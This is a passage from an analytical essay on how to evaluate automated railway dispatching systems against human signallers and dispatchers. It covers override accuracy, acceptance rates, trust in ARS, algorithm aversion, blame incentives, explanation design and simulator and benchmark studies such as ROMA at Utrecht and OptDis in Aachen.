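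The formula also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the machine's choice saves one minute in each of the 95 disagreements where it is better, but adds ten minutes in each of the 45 where it is worse. Always following the machine would then add 355 minutes of delay compared with always following the operator. An evaluator should report the difference in delay as well as the number of disagreements in which each choice was better.

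### Broken legs

Even if the machine is right in 68% of disagreements, it doesn't follow that the operator should always defer to it. For example, 20 of 100 disagreements might depend on information that only the operator has. The operator would be right in 18 of those 20, and the machine would be right in 66 of the other 80.

Always follow the machine: 2 + 66 = 68 right decisions

Defer to the operator in the 20: 18 + 66 = 84 right decisions

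In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from 1954, a formula puts the probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody should use the formula's figure for tonight, however good its record is. Train 5D11 is a similar case, because calculations of relative delay are irrelevant to a train that can't move.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the relevant question is often whether human judgement can improve on the best feasible algorithm, not which does better on average. In the example, the operator is right in only 32 of the 100 disagreements but still adds 16 right decisions.

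One objection to letting operators overrule the machine is that people see exceptions too often. In the comparisons Meehl collected, clinicians sometimes had more information than the formula and still did no better. An operator may also think a case is exceptional only because the machine chose differently than the operator would have.

If the operator also claims special knowledge in some of the 80 ordinary disagreements, and the machine is right in those at its usual rate of 66 in 80, each false claim loses 0.65 right decisions on average. Deferring to the operator in the 20 real cases gained 16 right decisions, so about 25 false claims would cancel that gain. With 40 false claims, the total falls to 58 right decisions, ten fewer than if the operator had never overridden the machine. In this example, overriding is worthwhile only if at least about 45% of the claimed broken legs are real.

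Nobody appears to have measured this proportion for dispatchers, but evidence from the courts suggests that it varies widely from person to person. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms that advise judges, describes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. When the researchers gave a statistical model additional information, it predicted those judges' decisions better and the underperforming judges' decisions worse, so the better judges seem to have been responding to relevant information.

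The same review covers a less encouraging result. Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from algorithmic advice on sentencing, and race was associated with longer sentences for black offenders. Overrides can thus follow a consistent pattern without reflecting any useful knowledge. In a laboratory study by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. On balance, their departures from its advice made them less accurate. (Laboratory participants may have no private information to contribute, so a signaller with a telephone could do better.)

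People don't reliably know when to trust an algorithm over their own judgment. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites experiments in which people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

A railway can reduce the problem by asking signallers to support each override with a fact that someone else can check, such as a driver's report of a door fault. "That train always causes trouble" would count only if the delay records supported it. The evaluator can then calculate how often each operator, and each kind of reason, is right. If one kind of reason is usually right, the railway should try to give the machine that information. For example, if the machine receives reports of failed trains, signallers don't need to override it for that reason.

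### Why acceptance rates prove little

Lamorgese and colleagues helped develop the dispatching systems they report on. They claim that dispatchers follow the systems' suggestions "in almost all cases", but give no figures and do not explain how the statistics were collected. Even an exact, independent figure would be weak evidence of whether the suggestions were better than the dispatchers' own choices.

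Machines of very different quality can have the same agreement rate. The machine in the table agrees with the operator 86% of the time. A machine that is right only 85% of the time could also have that rate, if it was right in 45 of the 140 disagreements and the operator was right in the other 95. A machine that copied the operator exactly would agree 100% of the time and improve nothing, while a perfect machine would agree with this operator only 90% of the time.

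Most dispatching situations are easy. Suppose a system makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 950 are obvious, such as letting a punctual train go ahead when nothing else is near. Dispatchers accept all the obvious ones and reject 20 of the 50 difficult ones. The acceptance rate is 98%, even though dispatchers rejected 40% of the difficult suggestions, where they might need a computer's help.

Operating rules can also raise agreement. The dispatcher's and the program's choices will tend to match where both must follow the same rules for resolving train conflicts, as in Italy and Latvia. When Lamorgese and colleagues removed the rules in a computational test on one Italian line, the share of trains reaching their destination at most five minutes late rose from 90% to 95%. The program did better by this measure without the rules, but dispatchers used to them might well have accepted fewer of its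 suggestions.

In Italy, the dispatcher sees a ranked list of plans and often takes the first, which may be the best or just the quickest to accept. *Discretion in the Loop* cites research in which people relied on algorithms more when they had to decide quickly, as dispatchers do. Once dispatchers have seen a suggestion, nobody can tell from their acceptance what they would have done without it.

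The effort of checking recommendations can also make operators less likely to accept them. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) describes a tool built for the company that runs most of Germany's rail network. Its recommendations appear in a separate window, and the dispatcher has to find the trains concerned in the main control system before judging them. The developers want to show each recommendation next to the conflict on the main display, where the dispatcher can accept or reject it. Acceptance could rise after that change even if the recommendations were no better.

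Low acceptance is equally hard to interpret. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) reports a trial of a system that told drivers when to depart to keep services evenly spaced. Drivers left within 45 seconds of the instructed time on 28 of 80 occasions (35%). They followed instructions less often when these were further from the timetable, and those who did not comply tended to leave closer to the scheduled time. The researchers attribute this partly to the transit agency's emphasis on punctuality. The drivers were apparently trying to keep to the timetable, so their low compliance doesn't show that the instructions were bad at spacing services evenly.

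The near-universal acceptance that Lamorgese and colleagues report still suggests that the plans were usable, because dispatchers would probably not keep following a system whose plans were unworkable or plainly foolish. To claim that the plans were also better than the dispatchers' own, the developers would need to show what the dispatchers would have done unaided, and which choice led to less delay.

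### How to adjudicate

A sound comparison starts with a log of the machine's and the operator's choices, made independently. The simplest method is to record the operator's choice before the machine's appears on the screen. Where this would slow live traffic, a second operator can make the choice from the same information away from the controls. A log of accepted and rejected recommendations, which a tool like ADA-PMB could supply, is less useful because the operator saw the machine's advice before choosing.

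The log should include all the information available to the machine and the operator when they disagreed. For the machine, this means its timetable data, train positions, objective function and any alternatives it evaluated. For the operator, it also means telephone calls and messages from other staff. If the log contains only train positions, a signaller who held a train because its driver had reported a fault will appear to have held it for no reason. The operator should give a short reason for the decision at the time or soon after, before anyone knows how it turned out.

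Assessors should not know whether the machine or the operator made each choice. The evaluator can draw both plans in the same format, label them A and B at random, and remove clues such as departure times precise to the second. The assessors should see the information available at the time but not what happened next. After judging the plans, they can guess which ones came from the machine. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed and their preferences may reflect what they think of computers.

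The delay from each choice has to be estimated with a simulated replay, because the operator and the machine cannot both control the same trains. Both choices should be replayed, including the one that was carried out, so that the same simulator errors affect both. If only the choice that was not carried out is simulated and then compared with what really happened, a simulator whose trains always leave stations promptly will make that choice look better than it would have been. Replaying both still requires an accurate simulator.

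Both replays should also have the same controller, human or automated, running the trains after the disputed decision. Otherwise, differences in later decisions could make the better choice look worse. Each replay needs to run until the effects of the disputed decision have died away, which could take hours on a busy network.

Two comparisons are useful, one in which each side has its original information and one in which the machine also receives what the operator knew. If the operator does better in the first but not the second, the machine lacked data it needed, and its method of choosing may be sound. The railway can then decide whether supplying the data would be cheaper than relying on operators to step in.

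The evaluator should also sample cases where the machine and the operator agree. These cases don't affect the difference between a and h, but without them the evaluator can't tell whether both are right 95% of the time or 60%. Shared errors are likely when both rely on the same faulty input, such as an out-of-date timetable. In the table, both are wrong in 5 of their 860 agreements. A random sample of 100 agreements would miss all five more than half the time, so the evaluator should take extra cases from periods of heavy delay, when a shared mistake is more likely and has worse consequences.

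When the machine and the operator choose the same plan, the assessors need a plan from another source to compare it with. It could come from a panel of experienced dispatchers working without time pressure, or from a program that searches for an hour instead of a few seconds. Mixing these cases in with the disagreements also prevents the assessors from assuming that one of the two plans came from the machine.

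## Why operators distrust automated decisions

Operators may keep overriding an automated system even after a careful comparison has favoured it. Some will have good reasons. Others may have seen it make a mistake years ago, or may never have learned how it makes decisions. A railway needs to know why its operators override the system, because a bad system needs reprogramming, while operators who are unfamiliar with a good one may only need a few months of practice.

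### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the operator's belief that the automation will do its job well. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving a train to automatic route setting (ARS) when the signaller could have set its route manually. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it performs, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Acceptance is the vaguest term, since it can mean taking a particular suggestion or being willing to work with the system at all.

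Operators sometimes rely on automation they don't trust. One signaller told Balfe that he hadn't trusted ARS since early in his career, when a colleague described it as just a "signal puller". He also said that he needed it in order to work his area, but sometimes switched it off on quiet weekends because watching it was boring.

Trust is calibrated when an operator's reliance matches how well the automation performs in the situation. Over-reliance is depending on the automation where it performs badly, and disuse is avoiding it where it performs well. Suppose ARS and a signaller could each make the same 1,000 decisions, 900 in normal running and 100 during disruption. ARS is right in 98% of the normal cases and 50% of the disrupted ones, while the signaller is right in 95% and 80%.

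| Who decides | Right in normal running | Right in disruption | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARS always | 882 | 50 | 932 |
| Signaller always | 855 | 80 | 935 |
| ARS in normal running, signaller in disruption | 882 | 80 | 962 |

Complete trust and complete distrust give almost the same result here. The signaller does better if he knows when to take over, and a general question such as "Do you trust ARS?" can't show whether he does.

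### What signallers say about ARS

*Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (Balfe, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) reports in-depth interviews with 10 ARS users. It concludes that signallers generally have little understanding of ARS or ability to predict it, but have found largely successful ways of coping.

Balfe's thesis describes what appear to be the same interviews in more detail. Eight of the ten interviewees were working signallers, and two were former signallers who had managed control centres. She talked to the working signallers at their workstations, where they could point to examples. She also went through eight videos that other researchers had made at Liverpool Street in 1999. Those researchers were studying signallers' strategies in general, so they probably didn't prompt the complaints about ARS.

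Most interviewees liked ARS, with reservations. "ARS is a wonderful tool, but that's all it is," one said. The most discussed subject in the interviews and videos was whether signallers could predict what ARS would do. They knew that it matches trains to a timetable, but few could explain how it chooses between late trains. One had worked with it for several years and still didn't understand it. This isn't surprising, since the nine-week course for new signallers didn't cover ARS, and signallers moving to an ARS centre had to learn their workstations with ARS switched off.

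Signallers often intervened because they didn't know what ARS was about to do. In one video, a signaller places a reminder on a signal in case ARS sends a train out in front of another. ARS might have held the train anyway, so an evaluator shouldn't count the reminder as a disagreement.

One signaller's ARS followed the timetable without trying to resolve conflicts. He was the only one who praised the system without reservation, and the only one who found it predictable. His answers are weak evidence because they come from one person, but they suggest that operators can trust a simple system more than a more capable one.

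High expectations may have increased signallers' distrust. Some remembered being told that ARS would run the trains while they watched. In an experiment by Merritt and Ilgen, the people with the highest expectations of automation lost the most trust when it failed.

The signallers' distrust was mainly about delay. Several said they trusted the interlocking completely, and one trusted ARS because the interlocking was underneath it as a safety net.

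### Ninety minutes at the workstation

Balfe watched 21 signallers at eight workstations in four control centres to find out what they do with ARS. All had at least five years' experience with the system. She held three sessions at each workstation, always from 4.30 to 6 in the afternoon, and three signallers were each on duty for two of the 24 sessions. Every five seconds she recorded whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling, which she called quiet time. One centre needed a sixth category for level-crossing cameras. A second observer, once trained, agreed with her 80% of the time.

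On average, signallers spent 48% of the session monitoring, 22% in quiet time and 9% intervening, but intervention ranged from 1% to 19% of a session, or about 1 to 17 minutes. The trains at each workstation were nearly the same every afternoon, so Balfe attributes most of the variation to the individual signallers.

After the session, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point agreement scale. All of them agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, but their answers about disturbed conditions were strongly negative. Most thought it less competent than a signaller. Overall trust was neutral.

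Balfe then looked for a link between the signallers' answers and their behaviour. She left out repeat sessions and two sessions with significant disruption, which left 19 signallers. She rated each one low, medium or high for monitoring, intervention and quiet time, relative to others on the same workstation. The eight who intervened least were more likely than the five who intervened most to say that they trusted ARS and understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. Those who intervened most more often called it unpredictable.

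### How strong the link is

Nineteen statements and three activities make 57 comparisons. If signallers' opinions were unrelated to their behaviour, testing at the 5% level would still produce about three significant differences by chance. There were nine: seven for intervention, two for quiet time and none for monitoring. If the comparisons were independent, nine or more would occur by chance in only about one in 500 such studies.

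The answers weren't independent, however. Someone who finds ARS unpredictable will probably also say they don't understand or trust it. If chance put two or three such people in the group of five high interveners, several statements would show a difference in the same direction. A strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a probability below about 0.1% for each result, and the strongest of the nine had a probability of about 1.6%. The link is plausible, but it needs to be tested again with more signallers.

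A single session is also a poor basis for calling someone a high intervener. One signaller spent very different amounts of time intervening on two days at the same workstation, though everything was running smoothly on both. Another had chosen not to use ARS at all, so he set every route himself, which probably put him in the high group. That group had only five people, so one such case could noticeably change its average.

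Even a solid link would not show which factor causes the other. Signallers who don't understand ARS may intervene more to be safe. But those who intervene often see less of what ARS would have done, so they have fewer chances to learn how it behaves. Signallers also filled in the questionnaire straight after the session, when having just intervened many times could have lowered their opinion of the system.

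Signallers who intervened often had similar opinions of ARS's competence to those who intervened less. Balfe suggests that this may be because signallers largely agree about how competent ARS is. If they all think that it copes badly with disruption, this opinion can't explain why some intervene more than others, but it could still be the main reason why all of them intervene. The finding therefore doesn't show that understanding matters more to signallers than competence. Earlier laboratory research by Muir and Moray found that competence was the strongest influence on trust.

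The questionnaire also measured how well signallers thought they understood ARS, which may differ from how well they actually understood it. The study did not score the interventions, so it can't show whether high or low trust was better calibrated. The signaller who spent 17 minutes intervening may have prevented a great deal of delay or caused some.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Experiments in other fields have tested how people react when they see an algorithm make mistakes. In five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants see forecasts by an algorithm, a person, both or neither, then choose whether to tie their own rewards to the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.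 People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human forecaster after seeing them make the same mistake.

Some of this difference may be reasonable, because a person may learn from a mistake, while a fixed program will repeat it whenever the same situation arises. Signallers know of junctions where ARS regularly makes the same poor choice, so a single visible error there does predict more. But this can't justify choosing the worse forecaster after seeing both, because the algorithm's record already includes its repeated mistakes.

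The results don't show a dislike of algorithms as such, since people who hadn't seen the algorithm's forecasts were more willing to choose it. In some of the experiments cited in *Discretion in the Loop*, people instead relied on an algorithm too much. In three further studies, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, though their changes often made the forecasts worse.

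Signallers' use of ARS fits the later result better than the earlier one. They have watched it make mistakes for years, and nearly all still use it. They can overrule it if they act in time, which may partly explain why they tolerate its errors. But on a busy workstation they have little choice, because one person could hardly set all the routes manually.

### Rejecting one's own solution

Operators may also reject a good suggestion because it isn't how they would have solved the problem. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested this with 16 professional air traffic controllers, who had to keep aircraft apart in a simulator with the help of suggested solutions. Some of the suggestions, called conformal, were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, presented as advice from a machine. The controllers accepted conformal suggestions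 more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

Controllers still rejected some of their own solutions when they believed automation had produced them. This could be prejudice against machines, or it might only reflect inconsistency. A controller who solves the same conflict the same way four times out of five might reject one replay in five, whatever its source. The way the display presents a solution could also make it hard to recognise.

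Westin, Borst and Hilburn designed a follow-up with 14 controllers to examine these three explanations separately: bias against the source, inconsistency and the display. For *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) had experienced controllers and trainees repeat the same traffic scenario to measure how consistent each person was and how much they agreed with each other. An evaluator needs such a baseline before attributing rejections to bias. If a controller rejects 20% of replays of his own solutions when they are labelled as a machine's, and also departs from his own solution 20% of the time without any advice, his inconsistency alone would explain the rejections.

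More recent European studies have used machine learning instead of replays. One project recorded how operational controllers solved conflicts and trained models on the results. It then gave them advice based on their own style, their group's average or an optimised solution. In simulations with 34 controllers, the degree of personalisation affected how often they accepted the advice and how much they agreed with it. Their response to the optimised solution depended particularly on how far apart it aimed to keep the aircraft.

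These results suggest that a supplier could raise acceptance just by making the machine imitate its users.

### Warranted distrust and unfamiliarity

Much of the distrust of ARS is warranted. When equipment fails, ARS continues to set routes as though the whole railway were available. Signallers complained that the system ignores speed restrictions and how fast different trains run. One remarked in 1999 that its logic dated from about 1988, although the railway's priorities had since changed.

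ARS can still help some signallers during disruption. Several of those Balfe interviewed switched it off around an incident but valued it for running trains elsewhere on the workstation while they dealt with the problem. Others found that the trouble spread and that ARS made it worse. How far a signaller should trust ARS during an incident may therefore depend on the track layout and on how well engineers have programmed ARS for the area.

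Other distrust seems to come from unfamiliarity. ARS follows fixed rules, so it always makes the same decision in the same circumstances, but six signallers disagreed that it does. If its decision changed from one day to the next, the situation must have changed too, perhaps without their noticing. Another signaller, who had learned his workstation without ARS, preferred not to use it but said he might with more practice.

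In Edinburgh, signallers at first preferred to work without ARS, but managers insisted that they leave it on, and in time most seemed to prefer it. Familiarity may explain the change, but Balfe points out that the system's programming and timetable data probably improved over the same period, which could also explain it.

Asking signallers whether a system is useful won't show which of the two kinds of distrust they have. Charles (2014), in *Using Cognitive Artefacts to Aid Decision-Making in Railway Signalling Operations*, studied how signallers adopted Train Graph, a planning tool that plots train movements against time. Trust influenced whether they found it useful or easy to use, so a low usefulness rating may partly reflect distrust.

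A better method is to have signallers list in advance the situations in which they would take over from ARS, and then to compare its decisions with theirs both on and off the list. If ARS does worse than the signallers only in the listed situations, their distrust is well calibrated. If it does just as well there as elsewhere, the list probably reflects habit or old experience. (The evaluator should score the decisions without knowing which situations were on the list.)

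### Who answers for the delay

An operator worried about blame may also reject a good suggestion or let a bad decision through. Most of the signallers Balfe interviewed considered themselves responsible for running the trains, whether or not ARS set the routes. A few disagreed. One thought it better not to stop ARS from making a stupid move, because any resulting delay would "go down" to him.

Suppose an intervention has an 80% chance of saving five minutes and a 20% chance of adding five. It saves three minutes on average, so the railway should want the signaller to intervene. But if managers hold him responsible only for delays that follow his own interventions, he gains nothing by intervening and has a 20% chance of having to explain a five-minute delay. It is safest for him to leave ARS alone even when he distrusts it, so an evaluator who looked only at his behaviour would conclude that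 he trusted it.

Advisory systems can give operators an incentive to reject unfamiliar suggestions, even when those suggestions are better on average. A dispatcher who approves a suggestion is usually held responsible for the result. If an unusual suggestion fails, "the computer recommended it" may be a weak defence, whereas colleagues will understand a conventional decision that turned out badly. Baron and Hershey showed that people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, which strengthens this incentive.

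Golightly and Dadashi, in *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, recommend that the people who manage disruption remain responsible for it, see the reasoning behind each option, and be able to change the plan as the incident develops. These recommendations depend on each other, because it would be unfair to hold people responsible for decisions they could not check or change. A railway could also make the incentives more even by reviewing a sample of accepted and rejected suggestions together, judging each on the information available at the time.

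### Explanations and displays

As a remedy, signallers most often ask to know what the automation is about to do. They can query ARS about a particular train, but the response doesn't always help. One signaller asked why ARS would not extend a train's route beyond the next junction. The response was that ARS had already requested the signal, but this referred to the part of the route he could see on his screen.

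Ease of access also matters. At one workstation in Ashford, signallers had to leave one of their signalling screens to query ARS, and Balfe never saw any of them query it. She recommends displaying the information constantly, and ideally early enough for the signaller to intervene, which would require ARS to plan ahead.

An explanation can also increase trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. In laboratory work by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who learned why an automated aid might make mistakes continued to trust and use it. Their continued use is beneficial if the aid performs better than they do, but dangerous otherwise.

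The table gives an invented example with 100 difficult suggestions, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. Each case has only two possible orders of trains, so rejecting a wrong suggestion leads to the right decision.

| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions rejected | Acceptance rate | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 55% | 75 |
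| Persuasive explanation | 55 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 85% | 65 |
| Informative explanation | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 58% | 90 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance by 30 percentage points and makes dispatchers' decisions worse, while the informative one helps them tell good suggestions from bad ones but hardly changes acceptance. An evaluator who measured only trust or acceptance would pick the wrong explanation. To avoid this, the evaluator has to include suggestions known to be wrong and check whether dispatchers reject more of them.

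Experiments with controllers have begun to vary explanations and conformance together. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* describes two simulations in which nine trainee controllers used displays that showed different amounts of the machine's reasoning. The trainees perceived and used the displays differently, and they accepted conformal solutions more often than others. Results from nine trainees are weak evidence of how experienced controllers would respond.

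People can perform a task better without understanding it better. Charles asked people with no signalling experience to reassign trains to platforms using one of three types of tool. Those with an automated electronic tool managed the station more efficiently than those with a simple list, but those with the list understood the task better. The automated tool would give better results on an ordinary day, but if it failed, the people who had worked from the list might be better prepared to take over.

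One of the principles that Golightly and Dadashi apply to railways is that automation should indicate when it isn't suited to the situation. For example, ARS could warn the signaller that a train it is prioritising hasn't moved for several minutes. ARS would still have no data on why the train had stopped, but the signaller could call the driver to find out.

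## Tests in simulators and railway laboratories

A simulator can test a signaller and a program on the same late-running afternoon, with the same trains, delays and closed platform. This is never possible in live traffic, where two Tuesdays with an identical timetable will still differ in weather, passenger numbers and equipment failures. These differences can easily hide the effect of who was in control.

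Suppose total delay varies between afternoons with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and automation saves 10 minutes on average. If the railway uses automation on some afternoons and operators alone on others, it will need about 288 afternoons of each before the saving reaches twice its standard error. In a simulator both can handle every afternoon, so the evaluator can work with the difference between the two results. If that difference has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, nine afternoons are enough. (Evaluators can recover part of this advantage in live service, for instance by comparing matched time slots on a metro.)

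The signaller and the program handle identical traffic only until they make different choices. After that, whichever made the worse early decision has more difficult traffic to manage. This is a fair consequence of the decision, but later conflicts are no longer the same test for both.

The least realistic tests use files of dispatching problems and involve no people. Replays of recorded traffic are closer to the real job, and simulator sessions with working operators and laboratories with physical model trains are closer still. More realistic tests take longer. A computer can work through 1,800 disturbances without an operator, while a dispatcher on a model railway may need two to four hours for each one.

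### Benchmark libraries

Most published dispatching programs solve one company's problem, and their developers seldom share the code or data, so readers can't tell whether one program is better than another or was just tested on easier problems. DISPLIB, a public library of dispatching problems, lets researchers compare programs on the same problems. Kloster and colleagues collected 112 problems with between 4 and 505 trains, put them in one file format, and supplied a program that checks whether a proposed schedule is feasible.

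Teams in the competition on these problems could use up to ten minutes of computing time per problem, although live dispatching usually allows only one or two. No team did best in every category, so a program that outperforms others on one railway may not do so on another. A test on a single company's data would not reveal this.

Some of the problems closely resemble real traffic. The rail equipment company Wabtec supplied snapshots of actual train positions over a few hours. The Norwegian problems use real timetables, with random delays added at a random time of day.

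Each problem is a single snapshot, however. The file lists where the trains are and the minimum time each movement takes, and the program schedules the rest of the day in one go. No train breaks down afterwards, and no driver reports anything that would make the schedule unusable. Some problems let a southbound train enter a single-track section at the same moment a northbound train leaves it. Taken literally, this would require trains of no length, but Kloster and colleagues allow it because real planning models do the same.

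The library also contains no human decisions, so researchers can use it to rank programs but not to show that any of them outperforms a dispatcher. A person or system dispatched the trains in the Wabtec snapshots, and a future version could include those decisions.

### Replaying recorded traffic

A replay of a recorded day includes human decisions, which a benchmark library lacks. The dispatcher made them under real pressure, without knowing that anyone would later use the day as a test.

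The main difficulty is that recorded delays already include the effects of the dispatcher's decisions. Suppose a train arrives at a station five minutes late, after waiting three minutes at a junction for another train. A program that would have sent it first should get credit for those three minutes. If the evaluator enters all five minutes as unavoidable delay, the program's better decision will appear to save nothing. Track occupation records help separate delay caused by dispatching from other delay, because they show when the train stood at a signal and which train was in the section ahead.

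Evaluators can also use the records to generate new days of traffic. To study the area around Utrecht Central, Corman, D'Ariano and colleagues analysed more than 33,000 arrivals, departures and other train events from April 2008 (*Effectiveness of dynamic reordering and rerouting of trains*). They fitted statistical distributions to the delays of each type of train and drew random delays from them. They then combined these delays with three states of the track, two of which had a platform out of use, to create 1,800 test situations.

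This method produces far more situations than a month of records and keeps the sizes of the delays realistic. But it can lose the connections between delays, because separate random draws will rarely make every train from one direction late together, as a storm does. The invented days also contain no decisions by a dispatcher.

### Rules in place of dispatchers

When no dispatcher takes part, researchers usually compare their program with a simple rule. At Utrecht, Corman and colleagues compared their program, ROMA, with three such rules. The first always kept trains in timetable order, and the second was first come, first served. The third imitated ARI, the Dutch automatic route-setting system, which uses first come, first served where tracks cross and timetable order where they merge. The table gives the averages over all 1,800 situations.

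| Method | Knock-on delay | Total delay | Trains at most three minutes late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timetable order | 50.1 seconds | 94.5 seconds | 83% |
| Rules like ARI's | 28.2 seconds | 74.3 seconds | 84% |
| First come, first served | 19.0 seconds | 65.5 seconds | 89% |
| ROMA, changing train order | 15.1 seconds | 61.2 seconds | 91% |
| ROMA, changing order and routes | 14.6 seconds | 60.8 seconds | 92% |

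The full version of ROMA cut knock-on delay by 71% compared with timetable order, 48% compared with the ARI rules and 23% compared with first come, first served. A supplier could accurately quote any of these figures, depending on the baseline it chose. Compared with first come, first served, ROMA reduced total delay by less than five seconds.

None of these figures compares ROMA with a dispatcher. In Dutch practice, ARI handles trains only while delays are small, and expert dispatchers decide the order of trains once delays pass a threshold. For the experiment, Corman and colleagues extended the ARI rules to delays of any size, so the rules also made the decisions that dispatchers would normally make.

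D'Ariano (2008), in *Improving real-time train dispatching*, concludes that the tool gives better solutions than "dispatching rules adopted by traffic controllers". This is easy to misread as a comparison with the controllers themselves, who can depart from such rules and do better. They may also do worse than a rule on a busy day, because they might overlook a train.

A program that can't beat first come, first served isn't worth testing against people. Timetable order is much easier to beat, at least at Utrecht, and some studies use no other baseline. *A Novel Tree Search Strategy for Real-Time Conflict Resolution in Railways*, by Knutsen, Mysterud and colleagues, uses it as the baseline for testing ways of searching for schedules on four Norwegian lines. The study can still compare search methods with each other, but the difference between its schedules and the baseline is little evidence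 of how much a railway would gain.

### Six signallers and a closed platform

Balfe and colleagues compared manual control, auto-routes and ARS in a study published in 2015, using a training simulator that works like a real workstation. The participants were six working signallers, all men with at least five years' experience in a large London signal box. They controlled an area they knew from their daily work.

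Each signaller ran the same half-hour of traffic three times, once with each method, in an order that varied between signallers. After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to route trains around it. The simulator gave each run a percentage score for how well the trains kept to the timetable. Every two minutes the signaller rated his workload on a nine-point scale.

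| | Manual control | Auto-routes | ARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Standard deviation of scores | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Mean workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Mean workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |

Practice doesn't seem to explain the scores. The signallers probably expected the closure by their second run, but scores averaged 81% on the first and second runs and 79% on the third.

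Auto-routes don't choose between trains, so the 6.7 points they added must come mainly from relieving the signaller of route-setting. ARS, which does choose, added another 3.0 points. On these figures, auto-routes gave more than two-thirds of the benefit of ARS over manual control without automating any decisions about priority. The difference between ARS and auto-routes was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers scored higher with auto-routes. But with only six signallers, a real benefit of three points could easily fail to reach significance.

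The score also favours ARS, which sets routes from the timetable. A signaller who held a train for connecting passengers would lose points, even if managers would have approved the delay.

Signallers remained in control while ARS was running, and they spent several times as long placing reminders with ARS as with the other methods. All three methods required reminders to protect the closed platform, so the researchers attribute the extra ones to signallers steering ARS. The score of 84.8% therefore reflects the combined performance of ARS and the signallers. It could be high because ARS made good decisions or because signallers prevented bad ones. The researchers had no measure of how often ARS's decisions were right after the closure, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

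Workload was lowest with ARS both before and after the closure, but it rose the most, by 1.92 points compared with 1.06 for auto-routes and 1.12 for manual control. Balfe and colleagues connect this with "clumsy automation", which helps most when the operator is least busy. A signaller who has left the routing to ARS has to work out what every train is doing before routing them around a closed platform. Even so, average workload with ARS after the closure was lower than with manual control before it.

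Signallers generally say that ARS performs well in normal running and badly in disruption. The experiment can't confirm this, because the simulator produced one score for the whole half-hour. The choice of disruption may also have helped ARS. The researchers chose a platform closure partly because it requires few telephone calls, since calls could have affected workload and obscured the effect of automation. This suited the workload measurements but removed a source of information that signallers have and ARS lacks. Fifteen minutes is also a short time to study a closure whose delays could build up over several hours.

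### One dispatcher against OptDis

*Evaluation of Dispatching Algorithms in a Railway Lab Under Realistic Conditions*, Liebhold's doctoral thesis, examined in 2024, compared a program called OptDis, working without a human operator, with one experienced dispatcher. Both handled the same disturbances on a model railway in a laboratory in Aachen, where the tracks represent about 100 km of line. Software drove the trains and set their routes, while OptDis or the dispatcher decided their order, speeds, stops and tracks.

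OptDis searched for a new schedule every 60 seconds and usually needed less than five seconds to compute it. Its main objective was to minimise delay weighted by train class and mass. A minute of delay to a high-speed train counted about 12.5 times as much as a minute to a local train. Freight trains had low weights relative to their mass, but still higher weights than local passenger trains.

The dispatcher had six screens, which included OptDis's own display. This display predicted where the trains would go and marked conflicts in advance but suggested no solutions. The dispatcher could also use it to try out a change and see the predicted effects before sending it to the trains. A dispatcher with these tools is a stronger comparator than one with an ordinary track diagram.

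Liebhold prepared 20 test cases on three timetables. Most of the delays were random, drawn from distributions with average values published by the German network operator, and she added four conflicts by hand. She scored each case by comparing the trains' delay at the start of the run with their delay at the end. The percentages below are changes in total weighted delay.

| Timetable | Test cases | OptDis | Dispatcher | Cases in which OptDis did better |
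| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light traffic, 9 trains an hour | 5 | −53% | −45% | 4 |
| Heavy traffic, 18 trains an hour | 5 | −10% | +26% | 5 |
| Densest traffic, 18 trains an hour | 10 | −29% | 0% | 9 |

(In the heavy-traffic timetable, the totals for the individual classes of train don't add up to the published weighted totals. Recalculating from the class totals changes both percentages but leaves the gap between them at about 36 points.)

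OptDis did better than the dispatcher in 18 of the 20 cases. Luck is a poor explanation for this, because if the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to OptDis would occur about once in 5,000 such experiments.

The weights matter more, because the test scored the dispatcher with the same weights that OptDis used in its objective. Liebhold gives figures for each class of train, so the cases can be scored in other ways.

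| How delay counts | OptDis better | Dispatcher better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OptDis's weights | 18 | 2 |
| Every train equally | 16 | 4 |
| Passenger trains equally, freight ignored | 9 | 11 |

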